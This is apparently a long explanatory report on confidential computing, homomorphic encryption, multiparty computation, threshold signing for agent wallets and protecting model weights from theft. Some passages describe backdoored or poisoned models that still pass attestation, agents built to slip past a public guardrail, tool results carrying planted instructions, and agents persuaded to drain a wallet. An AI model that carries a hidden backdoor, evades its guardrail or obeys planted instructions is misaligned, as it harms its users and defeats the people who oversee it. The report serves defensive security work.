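| TEE.fail | The server, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Theft of attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, and of signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

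Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single stolen record. Whoever has the key can sign a false report that a program on an unprotected machine is running in a TEE. The report would pass the hospital's check, and the hospital would send its decryption key to the attacker.

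NVIDIA's system is also affected because it builds on the processor's TEE. Chuang and colleagues combined forged Intel reports with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection.

Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks are outside these products' threat model, the set of attacks they are supposed to withstand. Intel keeps its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

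The companies had published this limit before the attacks, but it is hard to reconcile with their promise of protection from the cloud provider. Asad and colleagues point out that the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. Customers therefore distrust the company's software but trust the company not to tamper with the hardware. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* argues that such an attack requires the host's owner to be malicious as an organisation, and that an intruder in its systems could not carry it out. KU Leuven's researchers think maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could.

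An attacker can extract a key from a server at home and use it to forge reports, so good security at the hospital's data centre doesn't prevent forgery. If the hospital accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, it will accept the forged ones too. Chuang and colleagues say that some services have begun to verify that a server is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. A customer who takes these precautions and trusts the data centre's staff still gets useful protection from remote intruders and from administrators who have no physical access.

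### Fixes and new attacks

AMD has added protections against some physical attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates, starting in December 2025, for an attack that could have let someone with physical access run code on the chip's security processor. Asad and colleagues describe a start-up check for one kind of memory tampering, and the attestation report now records the check's completion. Neither measure stops TEE.fail.

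A more serious problem for some AMD customers emerged in May 2026. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) forged attestation reports on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware. They needed full control of the host's software, including the ability to replace its firmware. A malicious operator has this control, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attack.

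The attack defeats the firmware check in the hospital's pseudocode. AMD wanted to ensure that somebody who broke into old firmware could not sign reports as new firmware. Each chip therefore has a root secret, k₂₅₅, from which it calculates a chain of further secrets:

kᵢ₋₁ = Hash(kᵢ)

In simplified form, firmware version i signs with a key based on kᵢ, which is a hash of kᵢ₊₁. Nobody can reverse a hash, so a person who steals k₁₀ can calculate k₉ but not k₁₁. Shen and Qin obtained the root secret, from which they could calculate the key for every version. An attacker who does the same can claim that a vulnerable machine is fully updated, and the stolen secret still works after newer firmware is installed.

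Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, and told AMD about its two parts in January and April 2026. Customers are probably safest refusing attestation reports from Milan processors.

Operators can also learn something about a program in a TEE without breaking the encryption. In *TDXRay*, AMD responds to research in which host software traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine used. The trace reveals the pattern of a program's activity, but not the data directly. AMD regards such leaks as a known problem outside SEV-SNP's threat model and advises programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

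### What a valid report leaves open

Even on uncompromised hardware, an attestation report only identifies the code that started. If the approved program has a bug, an attacker can exploit it as on any other machine. If somebody inserted a back door before the program was measured, the report will correctly give the measurement of the backdoored program. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training will likewise pass attestation and then produce manipulated answers.

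Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, give a precise account of what a report can prove. They wanted developers to be able to prove that an agent's answer had passed through a guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe content. Let f be the public program that contains the guardrail, x the user's question and s the developer's agent, which stays secret. The answer is

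r = f(x, s).

The TEE signs a report containing a hash of f and a hash of the question x and the answer r together. The user calculates both hashes and compares them with those in the report. If they match and the signature is valid, r came from running f on x.

In tests, this check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the report and all 100 changes to the answer. But the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in the test data, so an unsafe answer can come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. The proof does not cover the agent, which the developer loads after the TEE has measured f.

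Attestation also can't establish that an agent's inputs are true. A tool may prove that it runs the expected software and still return false data or a document with planted instructions. When one agent delegates to another, each can prove which code it runs, but they pass on the user's request in ordinary language, which attestation doesn't check. If the first agent turns "book a refundable ticket" into "book a ticket", every attestation in the chain will still be valid.

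## What can be computed on data that stays encrypted or split between parties?

With confidential computing, the data's owner still has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. Two branches of cryptography remove the need to trust the hardware. In fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a server calculates on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result that only the key's holder can read. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties each hold a piece of the data that looks meaningless on its own, and they calculate on the pieces. Both methods can already run a language model, but they take far more time, memory or network traffic than ordinary computation.

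### Multiplying hidden numbers

RSA, a public-key encryption method from the 1970s, happens to allow one kind of calculation on encrypted numbers. In a tiny version, the public key consists of n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. Anyone can encrypt a number m by calculating m³ and taking the remainder after division by 33, written m³ mod 33. The owner decrypts a ciphertext c by calculating c⁷ mod 33. A server could then multiply 2 by 4 without receiving either number:

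1. The owner encrypts 2 as 2³ = 8, and 4 as 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31.
2. The server multiplies the ciphertexts. 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17.
3. The owner decrypts 17 by calculating 17⁷ mod 33, and gets 8, which is 2 × 4.

This works because a³ × b³ = (ab)³, so the product of two ciphertexts is the ciphertext of the product.

This toy example is insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Larger numbers would prevent that, but this simple form of RSA always turns the same number into the same ciphertext, so a server could encrypt its guesses with the public key and see which one matches the ciphertext it was given.

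It also can't add. The sum of the two ciphertexts is 8 + 31 = 39, or 6 modulo 33, and 6 decrypts to 30 instead of 2 + 4 = 6. A general method needs both addition and multiplication, which together let a server carry out any calculation, because a computer's logic reduces to adding and multiplying bits. Earlier schemes could do one or the other, and Craig Gentry's was the first to do both, according to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

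### Noise and bootstrapping

Secure schemes of this kind hide each message under a small random error, called noise, and every calculation makes the noise grow. A second toy example illustrates this with a secret key of 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds a small even number (the noise) and a multiple of 101 to it. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 505 = 512, and another is 1 + 4 + 303 = 308. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is even (0) or odd (1).

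| Calculation on ciphertexts | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit | Correct bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 308 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 + 308 = 820 | 12 | 0 | 0 (for bits, 1 + 1 = 0) |
| 512 × 308 = 157,696 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 157,696 × 308 = 48,570,368 | 74 | 0 | 1 |

The last line is wrong because the noise has grown too large. The remainder should be 7 × 5 × 5 = 175, which is odd, but no remainder can exceed 100, so it wraps around to 74, which is even. Multiplication increases the noise much faster than addition does.

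Gentry's solution, published in 2009, is called bootstrapping. Decryption removes noise, but the server can't decrypt because it doesn't have the key. Gentry noticed that decryption is itself a calculation, and that the server could perform it on encrypted data like any other:

1. The owner encrypts the secret key and gives the server the encrypted copy.
2. The server takes a noisy ciphertext c, which encrypts some message m.
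3. It runs the decryption procedure as a homomorphic calculation, with the encrypted key as one input and c as the other.
4. The output of decryption would be m. Because the server worked with an encrypted key, it gets a new encryption of m instead.

The old noise disappears, and the new ciphertext contains only the noise from step 3. For this to help, the decryption procedure must be simple enough to leave room for at least one more operation. The server can then alternate between calculating and bootstrapping indefinitely.

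### Thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

Most work on encrypted language models uses CKKS, a scheme from 2017 named after its designers, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS encrypts a list of decimal numbers at once and returns approximate results, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors. With typical settings, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, each in its own slot.

The server can add two lists slot by slot, multiply them slot by slot, or rotate a list so that every number moves along. It can't pick out a single slot. To sum a list of four numbers, for example, it rotates and adds twice:

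```
x = [1, 2, 3, 4]
y = x + rotate(x, 2) = [1, 2, 3, 4] + [3, 4, 1, 2] = [4, 6, 4, 6]
z = y + rotate(y, 1) = [4, 6, 4, 6] + [6, 4, 6, 4] = [10, 10, 10, 10]
```

Programmers have to express every step of a model in these three operations. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting program depends on details such as the number of tokens in the prompt, so it doesn't carry over easily to another model or input size.

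Language models also need functions that additions and multiplications can't produce exactly, such as division and exponentials. Programmers replace these with polynomials. For instance, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.625, close to the true 1.649, but at x = 3 it gives 8.5, while the true value is about 20.1. A designer must therefore know the range of the values in advance, because the server can't check encrypted values. Jayashankar and colleagues leave the question of how these approximations handle unusual or attacker-chosen inputs for future work.

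A polynomial with more terms is more accurate but needs more multiplications in a row, and CKKS allows only a limited number of those before bootstrapping. Each ciphertext starts with a set of prime numbers, and a multiplication normally uses up one or more of them. Bootstrapping restores primes, but it needs many multiplications itself. In Cerium's configuration, it uses 33 levels of multiplication and leaves 18 for other computation.

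### A language model that reads encrypted prompts

Cerium is a system for running such programs on several GPUs. Jayashankar and colleagues used it to run Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. The prefill, in which the model processes the prompt before producing any output, took 43 seconds on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and included 5,890 bootstraps.

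Memory was as much of an obstacle as speed. The model's weights would take up about 16 GB in their usual 16-bit form, but they take up 112 TB in the form CKKS needs. Cerium reduces this to 982 GB by storing the weights without their repeated patterns, and moves them to the GPUs as needed. Encryption also enlarges the data from prompts. In *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate that the internal data for 1,024 tokens grows from about 2 MB to 1.3 GB.

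*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a prefill of the same model in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPUs. The table compares the two systems on several machines.

| System | Hardware | Prefill of Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 1 B200 | 0.02 s |
| Cerium | 1 B200 | 241 s |
| Cerium | 8 B200 | 43 s |
| Cerium | 8 H100 | 62 s |
| TurboFHE | 8 H100 | 25.3 s |
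| TurboFHE | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |

The table shows TurboFHE running about twice as fast as Cerium, but the two systems ran different programs. The TurboFHE team used its own version of Sylph, another team's method for turning Llama into encrypted arithmetic, and added two public tokens at the start of the prompt. When the team ran Cerium's program on both systems, using eight GPUs and a single layer of the model, TurboFHE was faster by a factor of 1.24 on the workstation GPUs and 1.10 on the H100s. Most of the gap in the table therefore seems to come from Sylph's method. Sylph's designers had already reported 20 seconds with hand-tuned software. TurboFHE's own contribution is to work out automatically how to divide the job among the available GPUs.

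Encryption had little effect on accuracy in these tests. With BERT-Base, a much smaller model that classifies text, Cerium scored 69.3% on a language test, the same as without encryption, and took 8.8 seconds per input. For Llama, Jayashankar et al. checked only multiple-choice questions, because the short prompt ruled out the standard tests. You et al. found that the model's final internal values differed from the correct ones by about 0.035%.

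On a single B200, encryption made the prefill about 12,000 times slower, whereas confidential computing slows a well-configured large model by a few percent. The prefill also produces only the first token of an answer. To generate the rest, the server would have to keep an encrypted record of the earlier tokens and update it at each step, and Jayashankar and colleagues do not yet have an efficient way to do this. They consider the current speed practical for work that can wait, such as computing a hospital's genetic risk scores, searching a law firm's client documents, or scanning proprietary code for security flaws.

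### What the encryption leaves exposed

Cerium hides the user's query and everything calculated from it. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted, so Cerium protects a user from a model provider but doesn't protect a provider's weights on a rented machine. Cerium also reveals the prompt's length, the number of generated tokens and the user's choice of model to the server.

Encryption also does not guarantee a correct answer. Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the server runs the agreed program, though it may try to learn the data. A dishonest server could run a cheaper model or a different calculation and return a properly encrypted wrong answer, and the user could not tell from the ciphertext. Attestation is stronger here because it at least identifies the code that started.

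An agent could use such a service without holding the decryption key. For example, an agent helping a doctor assess patients could send an encrypted record to the risk model, receive an encrypted score and deliver it to the doctor's computer, which decrypts it. The ciphertext is like one of Morris's sealed objects, except that another program can calculate with its contents without opening it. Even if an attacker controls the agent completely, it can't leak the record in readable form, though the doctor's decrypted score may reveal something about the record.

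Encrypting the agent's own model is harder. The model's tool calls would be encrypted, so the server couldn't read them or carry them out. For each call, the user's computer would have to decrypt it, run the tool, encrypt the result and send it back, then wait for another slow pass through the model.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Gong and colleagues explain that CKKS is secure only if a mathematical problem called Ring Learning With Errors (Ring-LWE) is hard to solve. In the basic version, Learning With Errors, an attacker has to find a secret list of numbers from many equations about it. This would be easy if the equations were exact, but each contains a small random error. These errors are the noise that bootstrapping has to control. The "ring" version adds algebraic structure to the equations, which makes encryption much more efficient but might also help an attacker. Both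 problems belong to lattice cryptography, named after the regular grids of points used to describe them.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, several of whose members had seen the work in advance, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* on 30 November. According to the assessment, Anthropic said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on mainstream systems without the extra structure.

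The group then considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that use structured lattices. The new attack needs vastly more computation to break these than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, also finds no practical attack and advises organisations that use the standards to change nothing for now.

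Both assessments cover the standards for key exchange and signatures. Neither includes a conclusion about homomorphic encryption, so they don't establish whether the new algorithm weakens CKKS.

### Adding numbers in pieces

MPC can hide data without encrypting it, by splitting each number into random shares. Suppose a client wants two servers, A and B, to add 7 and 5 modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The client splits 7 into 9 and 9, which add up to 18 and leave a remainder of 7. It splits 5 into 3 and 2.

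| | Server A | Server B | Both shares together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Second number | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 9 + 3 = 12 → 1 | 9 + 2 = 11 → 0 | 1 |

Each server adds its own shares without contacting the other. The client collects the two sums, 1 and 0, and adds them to get 1, which is 12 modulo 11. Real systems use a modulus far larger than any expected result, so the answer doesn't wrap around like this.

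One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Server A's 9 fits a secret of 7 if server B holds 9, a secret of 0 if B holds 2, and every other possible secret for some value of B's share. The client chose the split at random, so all these secrets are equally likely. This protection doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a faster computer would not help server A.

Splitting data between two servers protects it only if the servers keep their shares apart. If they combine their shares, they can read everything. A client might therefore choose servers run by two competing companies, or in two countries. If one cloud company runs both, the split protects the data only from somebody who breaks into just one of them. Cryptography can't force the servers to keep their shares apart, and a client can't detect when they don't, because servers that secretly pool their shares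 still return correct answers.

The client can also be one of the two parties, keeping one share and giving the other to the server. Nobody else can then combine the shares, but the client's computer has to take part in the whole calculation.

### Multiplying numbers in pieces

Multiplication is harder because the product of two sums includes cross terms. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, then xy contains x₁y₂, and no server holds both factors. The usual solution, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, describe, uses a precomputed set of numbers called a Beaver triple. It consists of random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, which the servers also hold as shares. The servers reveal two differences to each other, α = x − a and β = y − b, and then use

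xy = c + αb + βa + αβ.

Each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side, because α and β are now public and it has shares of a, b and c. Only one server adds αβ. To multiply 7 by 5 modulo 11 with a = 4, b = 6 and c = 24, or 2 modulo 11, the numbers could be:

| | Server A | Server B | Both shares together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| y | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 8 | 9 | 6 |
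| c | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| α = x − a | 8 | 6 | 3 (both servers see this) |
| β = y − b | 6 | 4 | 10 (both servers see this) |
| xy | 5 + 3×8 + 10×1 + 3×10 = 69 → 3 | 8 + 3×9 + 10×3 = 65 → 10 | 2 |

The answer is correct, since 35 leaves a remainder of 2. Revealing α = 3 is safe because a is random and nobody knows it, so x could still be anything. The servers must use each triple only once. If they subtracted the same a from two secrets, the difference between the revealed values would equal the difference between the secrets.

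The servers can produce the triples together in advance, which takes work, or a third party called a dealer can hand them out. The dealer knows a, so if it colludes with either server, it can recover x from α. The client therefore has to trust the dealer as well.

In MPC, the servers must exchange messages every time they multiply two secret numbers, so the network often determines the speed of the calculation. FHE avoids these exchanges because the client sends one ciphertext and waits for the result.

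More than two parties can take part. In Shamir sharing, each share is a point on a curve, and the secret is the curve's height at zero. For example, the line f(x) = 7 + 2x hides the secret 7, and modulo 11 it gives three parties the shares f(1) = 9, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 2. Any two of them can work out the line and recover the 7, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. Recovering a secret from a curve of degree d takes d + 1 shares. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) packs several secrets into one curve, which reduced total communication by a factor of up to 6.8 compared with an earlier system but weakens security. With eleven parties and a curve of degree 5, a single secret stays safe if five parties collude, but three packed secrets stay safe only if no more than three do.

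### Two servers and one prompt

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes one of the fastest systems for running language models between two servers. The client splits its prompt into shares. By default, the model's weights are public and both servers have a copy, so FuseFSS hides only the prompt and what the model calculates from it.

As with CKKS, most of the difficulty comes from functions other than addition and multiplication. FuseFSS handles them with function secret sharing. The servers first reveal a masked value x + r, where r is a random number that neither server knows. A dealer who knows r has prepared a pair of keys for the function. Each server uses its own key and x + r to compute a share of the answer, such as whether x is negative. Neither key reveals r on its own. FuseFSS describes every function of this type as a set of intervals with a simple polynomial for each, so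 one pair of lookups replaces a custom protocol for each function.

The size of a key could reveal something about r, so FuseFSS pads all keys for a given function to the same size. In a test of one common function, padding increased the calculation time from 0.264 to 1.014 milliseconds.

Ma and colleagues ran both servers' programs on GPUs in their own laboratory and compared FuseFSS with Sigma, the previous leader among systems of this type. For BERT-Base with 128 tokens, they report:

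| | Sigma | FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Measured time | 1.61 s | 1.15 s |
| Data exchanged, per server | 1.06 GB | 0.89 GB |
| Key material prepared in advance | 18.1 GB | 13.7 GB |
| Projected time, local network | 3.99 s | 3.36 s |
| Projected time, wider network | 11.12 s | 9.94 s |

They calculated the projections with the formula

time = computation + 2 × data ÷ bandwidth + rounds × delay,

where a round is one exchange of messages and the delay is the time a message takes to go out and back. The local network has a delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and the wider one has 4. FuseFSS's figures imply about 1,100 rounds. With servers on different continents and a delay of 100 milliseconds, those rounds alone would take almost two minutes. Clients therefore face a conflict. They want servers run by independent organisations, but the servers need to be close together to work quickly.

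For Llama-3.1-8B, FuseFSS took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens. It also needed 160 GB of key material, which the servers can use only once. Moving that much material over the 1 GB-per-second local network in the projections would take nearly three minutes. The 10.6-second figure excludes this transfer because the servers can receive the keys before the prompt arrives. But a service that answers prompts all day would have to produce and deliver new keys as fast as it uses them.

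### Larger models and longer prompts

It is hard to say which approach is best, because the systems can rarely be compared directly. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) checked every pair of 62 systems for differences in trust assumptions, model, accuracy and what the reported overhead includes. Only one of the 1,891 pairs was directly comparable, because one team had deliberately rebuilt the other's system. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that all parties follow the protocol, so their guarantees don't cover a party that cheats.

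Das and colleagues also found that the largest model anyone had run with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a limit that had not moved since 2024. Cerium and TurboFHE, with 8 billion, stay below it. To estimate the cost of a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues extrapolated from one published system of each type:

| Method | Projected time per token | Data exchanged per token |
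|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer (Sigma) | About 2 minutes | 58 GB |
| Three servers with secret shares | About 27 minutes | 21 GB |
| FHE and MPC combined | About 2.3 hours | 18 GB |
| FHE alone, one query at a time | About 4 hours | Not given |

Without protection, such a model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. The first line omits about 1.4 TB of key material, which would take some 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network. The FHE estimate is probably too pessimistic now, because it comes from an older system, NEXUS. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Cerium is about 86 times faster on the same number of GPUs. Even if FHE were a hundred times faster than the estimate, each token would take more than two minutes.

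Long prompts cause a separate problem for agents, whose contexts fill up with documents and tool results. In most language models, the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by encrypting a different kind of model, Mamba-2, whose work grows in proportion to length. Their system uses FHE for additions and multiplications and MPC for the other functions, with the client and the server as the two parties. A small model of this kind took 77 minutes to process 2,048 tokens on one GPU and 36 minutes on four, and an agent's context can easily be many times longer.

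### Signing with a key that nobody holds

Splitting a secret adds much less overhead when the calculation is small. A digital signature needs only a few operations, so several parties can sign together without assembling the key. This method, called threshold signing, avoids a weakness of credential brokers and hardware security modules, which keep a complete key in one place.

The toy RSA example shows how splitting a key works. To sign the message 2, the owner of the private key 7 calculates 2⁷ mod 33 = 29. Anyone can check the signature with the public key 3, because 29³ mod 33 = 2. The private key can be split into 12 and 15. These add up to 27, which gives the same result as 7 when used as the exponent, because powers mod 33 repeat every 20 steps.

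1. The first party calculates 2¹² mod 33 = 4.
2. The second party calculates 2¹⁵ mod 33 = 32.
3. Anyone can multiply the two results. 4 × 32 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29.

The result is an ordinary signature, and whoever checks it can't tell that two parties produced it. With keys of realistic size, nobody can compute a share from a partial result. In this example somebody had to know the 7 to split it, but in some protocols the parties create their shares together, so the whole key never exists anywhere.

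Splitting a key suits cryptocurrency wallets because whoever has a wallet's key can spend its contents, and nobody can reverse the payment. Suppose an agent pays for online services from a wallet whose key is split into three shares, any two of which can sign. The agent's software has one share, a signing service has another, and the owner keeps the third offline. For a normal payment, the agent's software and the service sign together. If the agent misbehaves or its share is lost, the owner and the service can move the money to a new wallet.

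| What an attacker controls | Can the attacker copy the key? | Which payments can the attacker make? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | No, only one share | Any that the signing service approves |
| The signing service | No, only one share | None without the agent's or the owner's share |
| Both | Yes | Any |

The parties can also replace their shares from time to time without changing the key. In the toy example, the first party could add 3 to its share and the second could subtract 3, which gives 15 and 12 and leaves the total unchanged. An attacker who stole the first party's share before the change and the second party's share afterward would have 12 and 12, which don't add up to the key.

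However, anyone who controls the agent can still request a signature. The agent's software will contribute its part, so the payment depends on the signing service. If the service signs whatever it receives, the attacker can empty the wallet without learning anything about the key, and so can someone who merely persuades the agent to spend. The service protects against this only if it applies its own rules, such as a daily limit, a list of approved recipients or a call to the owner for large sums. Like the approving component in Hartman's broker, it should ignore the agent's explanation of why a payment is needed.

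## Can a model be run without its weights being copied?

Threshold signing can keep a wallet's key in pieces because a signature takes only a few operations. A language model applies billions of weights to produce each token, and chips can do this at normal speed only if the weights are in readable form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from this constraint. Protecting the weights therefore means keeping every readable copy where nobody can take it.

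Stealing a model's weights spares a thief the expense of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards, and the developer can't revoke the weights as it could a stolen password.

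### Where the weights are

Most agents run on a hosted model, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. The same is true of any hosted model the agent calls as a tool. An attacker who fully controls the agent can run up a large bill on the model, but the agent's sandbox contains no weights to copy.

Outsiders can also get access to a model without getting its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 where an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Anthropic could end such access by closing the account.

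If an agent runs a model on its own machine, the weights may be an ordinary file that the agent can read. This doesn't matter for a model that anyone can download. A company that has trained a model on private data should run it on a separate server and let the agent send requests.

On the provider's side, the weights pass through several places:

| Stage | Where the weights are | Who could copy them if nothing else protects them |
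|---|---|---|
| Storage | Files on the developer's or a cloud company's disks, including backups | Anyone with access to the disks |
| Loading | On the way from disk through the server's main memory to the GPUs | The host operator, or someone who intercepts the traffic |
| Inference (running the model) | GPU memory, often divided among several GPUs | The host operator, someone with physical access, or a faulty program that runs the model |

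Researchers who fine-tune a model or study its internals also need systems with direct access to the weights. Someone who finds a forgotten backup can copy the weights from it despite all the other protections.

### Keys for approved servers only

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose giving the key only to a TEE that proves which program it is running. That program is a loader, which copies in the encrypted files, decrypts them and runs the model. To get the key, it sends its attestation report to a key management system, which holds keys and follows a written policy on who may use them.

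The weak point is the policy. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, anyone who may edit it can in effect decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the owner's administrator account could grant themselves access without attacking the TEE at all. The risk depends on where the key management system runs:

- **With the cloud company:** This is the most convenient choice, but it exposes the key to a stolen account and to the cloud company itself.
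- **On the owner's own machine:** This removes the cloud company, but the owner must build a secure service and check attestation reports correctly.
- **Inside the TEE:** The key never leaves the protected hardware. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but it is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

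The loader contains no secrets, so everyone involved can inspect it, including the owner, to confirm that it doesn't send out the weights, and users, to confirm that it doesn't send out their prompts. Whoever builds the program from source code could still add a back door. To detect this, each party can build it separately and compare the results, provided the build process always produces an identical file. The owner also has to remove retired versions from the policy. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw and receive the key.

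The design needs chips that support confidential computing, and large developers use several kinds of chip. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support it on the accelerator itself, and that Anthropic runs its models on TPUs as well as on chips from Amazon and NVIDIA. Jang concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre used to run them.

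### Fewer ways to reach the weights

Few people who work with a model need to read its weights. A researcher who wants to know whether a change improved the model can submit a job and receive the scores. RAND recommends restricting authorised staff to narrow interfaces of this kind from its third security level upward. These interfaces offer simple operations and make copying difficult. For the highest level, RAND recommends developing a device like a hardware security module that would run the model internally and return only its output.

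Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces ease this disagreement because they let more people use the weights without being able to copy them.

Some staff still need direct access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes how they get it. An employee identifies themselves with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person has to approve the request, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't get the weights with that account alone. Anthropic also blocks unapproved programs on company laptops and requires extra review of some changes to its security code.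 These measures were among more than 100 new controls.

### How long would a theft take?

Weights are unusually large for a secret. A password fits in a text message, but RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes. If a developer limits the traffic that can leave the servers, a thief who has broken through every other protection still has to wait:

time = size ÷ rate

Copying one terabyte at one megabyte per second takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. The table also includes a model with 229 billion weights, the size of MiniMax-M2.7, which takes up about 115 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

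| Limit on outgoing traffic | 1 terabyte | 115 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 4.4 months |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 1.3 days |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |

A thief can copy a model's weights faster by storing each one less precisely, so a developer should estimate the copying time from the smallest version that would still be useful.

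Ordinary answers take up little of the limit. At about 4 bytes of text per token, one megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 people who each receive 50. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would be enough for only 50 people. The total across all servers also matters, because an attacker who controlled 100 groups of servers, each allowed to send one megabyte per second, could take a different part of the model from each group and copy all of it in 2.8 hours.

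Slowing a theft to 11.6 days helps only if somebody notices it within that time. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until it would be very hard for a thief to finish before being detected. Introducing the limits had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard. They want hardware to enforce a network limit so low that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. To stay under the limit, a developer could remove a model's reasoning from its answers, or send out summaries of results instead of raw data. Training across several sites might become impossible, because people would have to carry large files between them on encrypted disks. A network limit doesn't stop someone from stealing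 a disk, so developers need physical security too.

The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely disrupt legitimate work. Both could be right, judging by the arithmetic, because a service that returns text can operate under a low limit, but one that produces video or trains models across several sites can't.

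### RAND's five levels and what developers report

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for discussing these protections. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of protections added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, basic encryption |
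| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, traffic limits enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

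The higher levels also require independent layers of security in case one fails, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the last two. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

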